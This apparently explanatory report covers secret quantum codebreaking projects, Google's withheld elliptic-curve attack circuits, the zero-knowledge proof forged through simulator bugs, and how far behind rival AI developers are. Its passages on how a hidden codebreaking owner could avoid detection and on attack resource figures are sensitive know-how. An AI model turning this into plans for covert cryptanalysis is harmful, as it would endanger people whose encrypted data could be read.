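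Suppose a company openly runs a machine with 26,000 atoms, and each round of error checks takes five milliseconds. Breaking one elliptic-curve key would take about 50 days by Cain and colleagues' method. If the company's engineers cut each round to one millisecond, the same machine would need ten days. They might do this by changing only the cameras, the software and the way the atoms move, and none of these changes would stand out in a list of purchases. A company starting with today's 500 atoms would find its progress harder to hide, because it would need many more atoms and probably more laser power. Oratomic's warning therefore applies mainly to the last stage of development. Oratomic has a commercial interest in persuading people that its technology is close to success.

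Small demonstrations may not give much warning either. Some researchers have proposed a series of public challenges in which quantum computers would break elliptic-curve keys of increasing length, from 6 bits to 256. Babbush and colleagues doubt that this would work. Their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per key bit, or roughly 144 for a 32-bit key and 1,200 for a 256-bit one. If a team learns to build many good logical qubits before it breaks its first 32-bit key, it may soon be able to break a full-length one. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compared asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce at least a small nuclear explosion. He suggested asking about error rates instead, as one might have asked the physicists how much uranium-235 they had.

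Outsiders can use resource estimates to judge how large a machine to look for, but the estimates will become less reliable if researchers stop publishing. Aaronson expects that to happen, though he has given no date. In February 2026 he suggested that the field should discuss whether to keep publishing such work openly. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him that her field had decided decades ago to publish such work after a waiting period, often 90 days, and this moved him towards her view. In April he wondered whether the field would soon have to keep its work secret, as Frisch and Peierls had, and the cryptographers he most respected again told him that "the answer is that you publish".

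So far, most researchers seem to agree with the cryptographers. Google withheld its circuits in March, but teams in France, Singapore and the United States published detailed work in October and November. Some groups could still be holding back better results. Ivezic has heard rumours that at least two companies are doing so, but says he cannot verify them.

An unpublished improvement would make a codebreaking machine easier to hide. If an agency knew how to break a key with 100,000 superconducting qubits while outsiders believed it took 500,000, it would need about 24 of IBM's planned refrigerators instead of 120. Analysts watching for a purchase of 120 refrigerators could miss a purchase of 24.

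### Catching the owner through use

Babbush and colleagues think a codebreaking quantum computer might first be detected on a blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency payments, before anyone announces it. Bitcoin owners sign each payment with a private key. More than 1.7 million bitcoin, almost 9% of the total, are in an old format that shows everyone the matching public key. A quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key and use it to transfer the bitcoin.

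Such a theft would be hard to recognise, because the network would accept the signature as the owner's. If coins that have not moved since 2010 move, their owner may have found an old hard drive. A machine that needs ten days per key could empty only about 36 such addresses a year. A fast machine could also steal a payment after its owner has sent it but before the network records it. Babbush and colleagues estimate that each attempt would have just under a 41% chance of success if breaking the key took nine minutes. These thefts would be more conspicuous, because the victims would know that somebody else had signed for their money, and many complaints at once would suggest a general weakness.

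An intelligence agency would have little reason to risk using the computer to steal bitcoin. The theft might bring in billions, but it would encourage everyone to replace the encryption that the agency wanted to break. A criminal group would be more tempted, and so might a company that expected competitors to catch up within months.

Forging signatures also risks discovery. If an attacker signed a malicious update in a software company's name, the company might later find its signature on a file it had never signed. Unlike the forged certificate in Flame, a signature made with the correct private key contains no traces of a mathematical attack, so investigators would probably suspect that someone had stolen the key. They might begin to suspect a quantum computer if the same thing happened to several companies that kept their keys in well-protected hardware.

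Factoring a public RSA challenge number is the clearest proof that someone can break RSA, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes. As Ivezic notes, a company that claims to have broken RSA can prove it this way without explaining its method. But these challenges can't expose an owner who wants to stay hidden, because an agency can test its machine privately. It can generate a key, give the public half to the quantum computer and compare the result with the private half.

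A careful owner would avoid all three and only read messages. It could record encrypted traffic and break the keys in its own building, leaving the sender's and recipient's computers untouched. The risk of exposure would come from acting on what it learned, as with Ultra, and similar cover stories could reduce that risk. The machine's speed would limit how much the owner could read, because many connections use a new temporary key each time. A machine that takes ten days per key could open about 36 recorded sessions a year, while one that takes 20 minutes could open about 26,000. The owner of the slower machine would have to choose only the most valuable messages, which would also make the machine harder to detect.

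### How far ahead a secret builder would have to be

It is very unlikely that anyone already has a codebreaking quantum computer. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest machines in mid-2026 had between 1,000 and 1,200 physical qubits, and no one had demonstrated more than 96 logical qubits. Breaking an elliptic-curve key takes about 1,200 logical qubits that work together through tens of millions of operations.

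If the number of atoms in working neutral-atom computers doubled every year, going from 500 to 26,000 would take almost six years. A secret programme three years ahead of the open laboratories would have about 4,000 atoms today, far too few for any published attack. It would need a lead of nearly six years, or a much better algorithm, to break keys now.

A secret programme needs a smaller lead as the open laboratories improve. Aaronson said in April 2026 that he could not rule out a codebreaking machine within three or four years. If an open laboratory were going to build one in early 2030, a secret programme with a one-year lead would have its own in early 2029. By then many companies would own large quantum computers, and one more would attract little attention. Parker's four arguments therefore weaken as the machine gets closer.

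They are still good arguments against the scenario that worried Parker most, in which a hostile government reads the world's messages for many years before anyone else can build such a machine. A secret lead of several months to two years is much easier to imagine. During that time, the machine's owner could read new messages and any older ones it had recorded, and it would lose access only as people replaced their encryption.

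## Google's withheld quantum circuits, March to June 2026

From about June 2025, Google had an unpublished shortcut for breaking elliptic-curve keys on a quantum computer. In March 2026 it announced that the shortcut existed but withheld the details. A French researcher published an equivalent two months later.

### A cheaper way to add points

The shortcut speeds up the slowest part of the attack on elliptic-curve keys, in which the quantum computer calculates aP + bQ for all values of a and b at once. For a 256-bit key, the plain method takes 512 additions of points on the curve, one for each bit of a and b. Designers reduce this to 32 by handling 16 bits at a time. For each group of bits, the computer looks up the right multiple of P or Q in a table and adds it. A lookup can replace one of the 32 additions, and an ordinary computer can do three more, which leaves 28.

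Each addition is a long sequence of gates, which are operations on qubits. One type, the Toffoli gate, acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. To add 1 to a three-bit number, for example, a circuit uses a Toffoli gate to flip the highest bit if the lower two are both 1. It then flips the middle bit if the lowest is 1, and finally flips the lowest. This turns 011 into 100, or 3 into 4. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so running the steps backwards turns 4 into 3. Toffoli gates are much harder to run on an error-corrected machine than most other gates, so their number largely determines how long an attack takes.

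Babbush and colleagues, the Google-led group that announced the result, gave upper limits for two versions of the circuit. One needs at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Table lookups add about 200,000 gates per addition, and 16 qubits overall. A full attack using the version with fewer qubits therefore takes 28 additions of 2.9 million Toffoli gates each, or about 81 million gates. The best earlier design for speed needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. A design from early 2026 needed only 1,100 qubits, but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates.

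### Why Google kept the circuit back

Craig Gidney found the shortcut. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he recalls that he meant to publish it, as he had with similar improvements, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He does not say who objected. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a codebreaking quantum computer within a few years, but puts the chance above 10%. If someone does, some companies, especially hardware makers, may not have replaced their encryption in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

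Saying nothing was also risky, because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off preparing for it. But publishing a number without evidence could look like scaremongering. Babbush and colleagues worried about this especially for cryptocurrencies, whose value depends partly on public confidence.

The Google group decided to publish the numbers with a proof, and compared this to how security researchers often announce a software flaw but withhold the details for a few months while users install a fix. The group thought withholding details for longer was justified because elliptic-curve cryptography will take far longer to replace. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that Google "engaged with the U.S. government" before publishing, and they urge other research teams to follow its example.

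### Proving that a secret circuit works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. A program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Anyone can use the proof to check that the program ran correctly, but nobody can tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit, and the program was a simulator that tested it.

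The simulator first computed a hash of the circuit, which Google published as a fingerprint. It then used the circuit's data to generate 9,024 random points to test. Google could not choose tests that suited its circuit, because any change to the circuit would also have changed the tests. The simulator ran the circuit on each point, checked the answer, and counted the qubits and Toffoli gates. An ordinary computer can do this because each test starts from definite zeros and ones instead of a superposition. If an answer had been wrong or a count had exceeded the stated limit, the simulator would have stopped without producing a result. Special software turned the record of the run into a short proof that anyone can check.

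A circuit that was wrong for more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about one in 2¹³⁰, of passing all 9,024 tests. The chance has to be that small because a cheat could keep altering a faulty circuit until one version happened to pass. The tests cannot rule out a lower error rate, but an attacker could tolerate one, since errors on 1% of inputs would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time.

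The proof covers a single point addition, and the computing resources needed for the whole attack can be derived from that using published methods. Babbush and colleagues point out that the proof system itself relies on elliptic curves, so anyone with a large enough quantum computer could forge a proof.

### A forgery without a quantum computer

About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof. It passed Google's checks even though it certified an impossible circuit, one with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates.

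Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found bugs in the simulator. To save computing time, it did not check that every gate in the circuit had a valid code number. When Ryan used a carefully chosen invalid number, the simulator carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also accepted a Toffoli gate that used the same qubit for both inputs and the output, which resets the qubit to 0 whatever it held before. No reversible circuit can do this. Ryan could therefore clear his working memory without the usual extra computation, although getting below Google's qubit count still took considerable work on the arithmetic. His circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

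Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Before the fix, though, nobody could tell a genuine proof from a forged one by checking it, so outsiders who believed the numbers were in practice relying on Google's reputation. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the simulator with good documentation.

### A match from Rennes

On 1 June, 62 days after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria posted two circuits of his own. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), he explains how they work and links to the code.

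| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Google's figures are upper limits, so the exact differences are uncertain, but Gidney accepted the match the same day and congratulated him.

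The hard part of adding two points is a division, which gives the slope of the line through them. Euclid's algorithm can do the division in hundreds of small steps, such as halving a number or subtracting one number from another. A reversible circuit can't overwrite its intermediate results as an ordinary computer would. Schrottenloher's circuit runs Euclid's algorithm on one pair of numbers, records only which steps it took, and then replays those steps on a second pair to get the answer. This takes less memory than working on both pairs at once. He also made use of the fact that arithmetic on Bitcoin's curve uses remainders on division by a prime only about 4.3 billion below 2²⁵⁶. Remainders are easy to compute when the prime is so close to a power of two.

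The idea of recording and replaying the steps came from Google, whose researchers had used it in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) dates that paper to October 2025. According to Gidney, the team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could work out what the proof hid.

Schrottenloher was also well prepared, having written the 1,100-qubit design from early 2026 with two co-authors. Within days of Google's announcement, another rival, a Chinese group, posted a method for doing the division with little memory, probably too soon for it to be a response. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) presented a design with only 835 logical qubits, though it needs about two billion Toffoli gates.

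### How much did the announcement help?

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, and he explains why such secrets are hard to keep. Quantum circuits share the same basic parts, so a team that wants to hide an improvement in one circuit also has to hide it in all the others. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and Gidney thinks that in a field as small as quantum computing, this could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, criminals and spies can learn from a proof whom to threaten. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly."

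The public contests that followed support his point about attention. In one, more than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to design a better point-addition circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest made the task easier by supplying one of the two points as ordinary data. A version that fits into the full attack needs 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million Toffoli gates, still fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. One of the organisers, Justin Drake, had also co-written the Google paper. By November, Guang and colleagues could cite designs for the whole attack with 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, less than half Google's lower figure.

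On the public record, Google led by about a year, and the lead was hidden for the first ten months. Gidney wrote on 1 June 2026 that he had found the shortcut "a year ago", about ten months before Google announced it. Nobody published a match in those ten months. The earlier designs listed by Babbush and colleagues all need far more qubits or far more gates, and Gidney calls Schrottenloher the first to match the result. An intelligence agency or another company could also have found the shortcut and kept quiet. Deliberate secrecy explains only part of Google's delay, since Gidney says he often takes months to write up a result.

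The dates alone are weak evidence that the announcement caused the match. If a match had been equally likely at any time in those twelve months, there was about a one in six chance that it would come in the last two months. If it became likely only after Google's October paper was out, the chance rises to about two in seven. The contests are better evidence, because the competitors had Google's numbers as a target.

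### The case for complete silence

Ivezic, the quantum security consultant, expects company lawyers and security officials to draw a different lesson than Gidney did, and their institutions to choose silence, as GCHQ and IBM did in the 1970s. In *The Coming CRQC Blackout* he argues that Google's secret came out because there was "something public to work back from". Rivals had precise numbers, earlier papers and the names of the team, and a laboratory that publishes nothing gives them none of these. Ivezic himself thinks openness is better for defenders.

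The ten months without a match are consistent with this view. But complete silence would have required Google to suppress more than one paper, including its October paper, which was not about codebreaking, and any others that used the same arithmetic. A company that did this for years would lose much of its open research, and probably some of its researchers. Google also could not have silenced the French and Chinese groups, which were already working on the same problem. IBM's secret lasted sixteen years in a field with very few outside researchers. In 2026, a secret circuit could perhaps have stayed secret for another year or two, but sixteen years seems unlikely.

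A laboratory that has never published on the subject could stay silent more easily, because nobody would know to look at its other work for clues and it would have no reputation to keep up.

### 1940 and the cryptographers' answer

In December 2025, Aaronson had already compared estimates of quantum attacks with Frisch and Peierls's memorandum on the atomic bomb. He pointed out how quickly physicists had moved from publishing to secrecy, since Frisch had helped to explain fission in *Nature* only thirteen months before he and Peierls wrote the memorandum. Cryptographers rejected the comparison.

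They argue that this case differs from the one in 1940, when nobody could protect a city against an atomic bomb and publishing the estimate would mainly have helped people to build one. Post-quantum cryptography already exists, and a frightening paper may persuade people to install it. Aaronson accepted that hackers might one day run published circuits on quantum computers rented over the internet, but he thought this risk had to be weighed against the "loud, clear, open warning" that publication gives everyone else. However, the usual waiting period of about 90 days is too short here, because replacing the encryption will take years.

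Google's numbers served as a warning even without the circuits. Writing in TIME a week after the announcement, Ostrovsky (2026) quotes Bas Westerbaan of the internet company Cloudflare on Google's and Oratomic's papers: "We'll need to speed up our efforts considerably." People deciding when to replace their encryption mostly need a figure they can trust. Schrottenloher's open circuits gave them better grounds for trusting it than a proof whose software had just turned out to have flaws.

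Attackers gained little from the circuits in June, because nobody has a machine that can run them. The argument for secrecy will get stronger as such machines get closer, since even a two-month delay could then matter. But Aaronson had doubted from the start that withholding the circuits would help for long. A reader of his blog recalled that in 2017, researchers announced an attack on a widely used method of making cryptographic keys but withheld the details, and someone else worked them out within a week.

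### What the US government could restrict

Google consulted the government voluntarily. Ivezic expects such consultations to become compulsory, and points to existing powers. Under the export rule of September 2024, officials by default refuse licences to share quantum technology with foreign nationals. Two presidential orders followed on 22 June 2026, one on quantum development and one on replacing vulnerable encryption. Ivezic writes that these orders will require some government contractors to report cryptographic weaknesses to the government.

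Ivezic also cites a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 that made Anthropic shut off its two most capable AI models for all customers within hours. He infers that the government could stop a quantum paper just as quickly. But that order cut off access to a product, and American export rules have generally not applied to openly published research. An order forbidding publication would be a much larger step, and Ivezic gives no example of one. His closest precedent is IBM, which kept its attack secret after discussions with the NSA. The government can also put a secrecy order on a patent application, but a company can avoid that by not applying for a patent.

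Informal pressure may therefore matter more than the law. A company that wants government contracts has good reason to agree when officials ask it to hold back a paper, and the public might never hear of the request. American officials have much less influence over researchers in Rennes or Beijing. If the officials had persuaded Google to say nothing in March, the first public warning of how little quantum computing it would take to break elliptic-curve keys might have come from France.

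## How far apart the leading AI developers are

Google's withheld circuits gave it a lead of about a year. Leads between AI developers are usually shorter, and outsiders can measure them by testing released models on the same questions.

### Measuring a lag

A company's lag is the time between the release of its model and the earlier release of the first rival model to score at least as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag for the main open-weight models since 2024. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index that combines several tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

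That figure depends on which dates one uses. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting from then makes the lag 52 days. The lag also grows until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best one on 3 December, so open-weight models were then 93 days behind.

This kind of lag is backward-looking. By 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and we can only forecast how long Moonshot will need to match it. Such a forecast can differ considerably from the measured lag. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), put Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, four to five months behind on one index. But it projected that Moonshot would need seven to eleven months to match Claude Mythos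 Preview, which Anthropic had offered to selected partners in April. Forecasts can also be too optimistic about the follower. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted parity on the day that Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### Why the published figures differ

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months.

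Both averages favor the open-weight models. In the 2026 analysis, Epoch randomly resampled the test results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average would have been six months rather than four.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by more, an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that some of the best early open-weight models came from Meta, an American company. Until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Chinese open-weight models were clearly further behind than open-weight models in general. Since then, the two groups have lagged by almost the same amount.

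The choice of tests affects the measured gap even more. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on a set of nine public tests, but eight to ten months behind on eight tests whose questions are mostly private. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, and sometimes on the test questions themselves. But some of the difference may come from how testers run the private tests. To protect their questions, they often run Chinese models on another company's servers, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. Private tests are still probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

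Even two indexes that aim to measure general ability can give different gaps for the same model. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to coding and to tasks that a model carries out as an agent. On Epoch's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

Chinese models are further behind at hacking. In a British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in such skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company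 Z.ai. In December 2026, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That puts Kimi K3.1 Pro four to five months behind at hacking, compared with only two months on Raschka's general index.

The measurements conflict on whether the lag is growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores, shows it falling from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the set of public and private tests, it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) chose new tests for each period because models eventually get nearly everything right on old ones. They found that open-weight models caught up about twice as fast in each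 period as in the one before. But they say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 beat it on their tests.

### Gaps between the American companies

The table also uses Epoch's May 2026 scores to compare the American companies. It shows the time between one company's release of a model and another company's release of a higher-scoring one.

| Earlier model | Rival model that passed it | Lag |
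|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | 79 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 19 February 2026 | 70 days |
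| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | Muse Spark (Meta), 8 April 2026 | 118 days |

Meta's lag looks shorter by Raschka's method. Muse Spark scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, and no rival had reached Muse Spark's score until 5 February, which puts Meta 62 days behind. The true lag is probably between this figure and the longer one, because scores jump when companies release new models.

The shortest lags in the table mean very little. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but Epoch's margin of error for each model spans about ten points. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, so a company may lag by 56 days only because its next release was not due yet.

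A company can also lead in something the index hardly measures. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Anthropic's model was three and a half months behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's scores. But according to Cloutier and colleagues, most specialists think reliable AI agents arrived with Claude Opus 4.5.

The leading AI developers were still close together in the autumn of 2026. When a Chinese company released Kimi K3.1 Pro, Willison listed the model's Artificial Analysis score as 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53.

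### From GPT-4 to Qwen2-72B

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In its technical report, the company gave test scores but withheld the model's size, training data, training compute and methods, citing competition and safety. It confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the usual design for language models, trained to predict text and then tuned using human feedback. It also said that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

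Rivals could infer that GPT-4 was mostly a larger and better version of something they already knew how to build. Published work helped with the rest. In July 2023, for example, Meta released its Llama 2 models with a long paper on how it had trained them. Chinese developers still had to collect and filter trillions of words of text and learn the largely tacit skill of keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks on one training run.

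The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 on Epoch's index appears to be Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, almost 15 months after GPT-4. It scored 125.5. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122.1, and the original March 2023 version scored about four points more, so Qwen2-72B may only have matched the original. Epoch estimates that Alibaba used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, a seventh of its estimate for GPT-4, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the whole delay.

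OpenAI kept its methods secret, but anyone with a subscription could compare GPT-4 with the alternatives and see that it was ahead.

### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Rivals had some warning. Cloutier and colleagues mention an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution and the company's hiring of Noam Brown, known for building game-playing AI that plans ahead. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time for each answer.

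OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. But the company hid the full reasoning from users, published only a few complete examples of it, and did not explain how it had set the rewards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with its weights and a paper on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Its researchers had to find out for themselves which rewards worked. They tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, as the earlier OpenAI paper had suggested, and a search method from game-playing programs, but could not get either to work well enough.

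A simpler method worked. The model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution, and the training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones, and nobody has to grade the reasoning. DeepSeek had published this method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, so the company was already working on relevant methods.

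OpenAI has never described o1's training in detail, so outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek rediscovered OpenAI's method or found a different one that works about as well.

Whether R1 ended the lead is also debatable. It scored 12 points below o1 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues used, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic had rebuilt the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic knew how to build a reasoning model long before it released its first one in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview.

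### How rivals catch up

Knowing that something works can be enough to get a rival started, as it was for Soviet planners after Hiroshima. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict protein shapes far better than earlier programs, but described the system only in outline. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, before DeepMind's full paper came out. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

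Hiring spreads tacit knowledge, but it tends to favour the leaders because they pay more. According to Epoch, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The flow of people may be changing, since The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

Developers can also learn from a rival through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This requires neither papers nor new staff. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Claude, which would contain 100 billion tokens at roughly 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models.

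DeepSeek's experiment also showed the limits of distillation. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way solved only 28.9%. A student model also learns mainly what its teacher can already do, so distillation is much more useful to a developer trying to catch up than to one trying to take the lead.

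It is hard to tell how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026, Chinese developers released no major flagship for more than two months, and some commentators took this as proof of dependence. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) offers Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, as a counterexample. But Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences were strengthened, so the release date is weak evidence that it didn't rely on distillation. Moonshot attributes the improvement in its earlier model, Kimi K3, to changes it made to the model's design.

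The fastest way to catch up would be to steal a model's weights. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China has growing motives to steal AI, because the best models now give an advantage in hacking and some are not on sale. He also described a newer danger, that thieves can copy the engineers' experience that companies are writing down for AI agents to use. If he is right, tacit knowledge will protect leads less than it did in nuclear weapons and lasers.

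Followers also make their own discoveries, which leaders copy. For example, the training method for DeepSeek's R1 was public before DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI. This exchange makes it hard to tell independent work from copying and limits how much a follower gains from open research.

### Why ten times the compute has not meant years

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This hasn't put the Chinese companies years behind, mainly because the leaders' compute grows so quickly that not long ago they had only as much as their followers have now.

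A simple model shows the effect. If the follower's compute grows at the same rate as the leader's, then

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(growth per year)

If training compute triples every year and better methods triple what each unit of compute can achieve, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a tenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about one year. If copying and distillation then let the follower get three times as much out of its compute, the disadvantage shrinks from tenfold to about threefold. The lag falls to between six and seven months, close to the half a year that Lohn gives for Chinese models. Epoch guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold but probably could not close it.

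The same formula shows how a multi-year gap could arise. If effective compute only doubled every year, a tenfold disadvantage would put the follower more than three years behind. If it grew ninefold every year, a two-year gap would require a hundredfold disadvantage.

The disadvantage may well grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and estimates that it is quadrupling each year. The leaders can also use their own best models to speed up their research. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company gets less of if people run its models on their own machines.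 The head of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

But Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually buy good ones at home. Lohn says that smugglers have already brought in billions of dollars' worth. He also argues that Chinese companies have a different goal, which is to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. If so, some of the measured lag is deliberate, and China could shorten it by concentrating its chips on one very large model.

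A lead of several years therefore looks unlikely as long as the leading developers keep selling their best models. If they stopped, such a lead would become more likely, because rivals could no longer learn from those models' answers. Outsiders could also no longer measure the lead.

All the lags measured so far compare only released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch warns that its figures may understate the true gap for this reason. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, which Cloutier and colleagues put at 218 days before its release. A comparison of the best released models in January 2023 would therefore have left it out. If Alibaba held Qwen2-72B for a month before its release, China's real lag was about 21 months instead of 15.

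## Unreleased models inside AI companies

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude. Both companies had been using versions of these models for months. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to its essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, but used it for safety research instead of selling it. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew that it had a chatbot at least five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

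### From working model to release

The companies' own documents give dates for several models.

| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first version | trained in spring 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 9 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | test scores announced on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
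| Claude Mythos Preview | in internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |
| Astra (OpenAI) | in training experiments by 20 July 2026 | after 1 September 2026 | more than 43 days |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | in heavy internal use by 14 August 2026 | none planned | – |

The starting dates mark different events, so the apparent fall from months to weeks is only a rough guide. GPT-4's interval starts at the end of training, while Claude Mythos Preview's starts when Anthropic's staff began using an early version that the company was still improving. The models also weren't equally secret. OpenAI announced o3's scores four months before anyone could buy it. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, and Microsoft had already been running it in its Bing search engine for five weeks without telling users.

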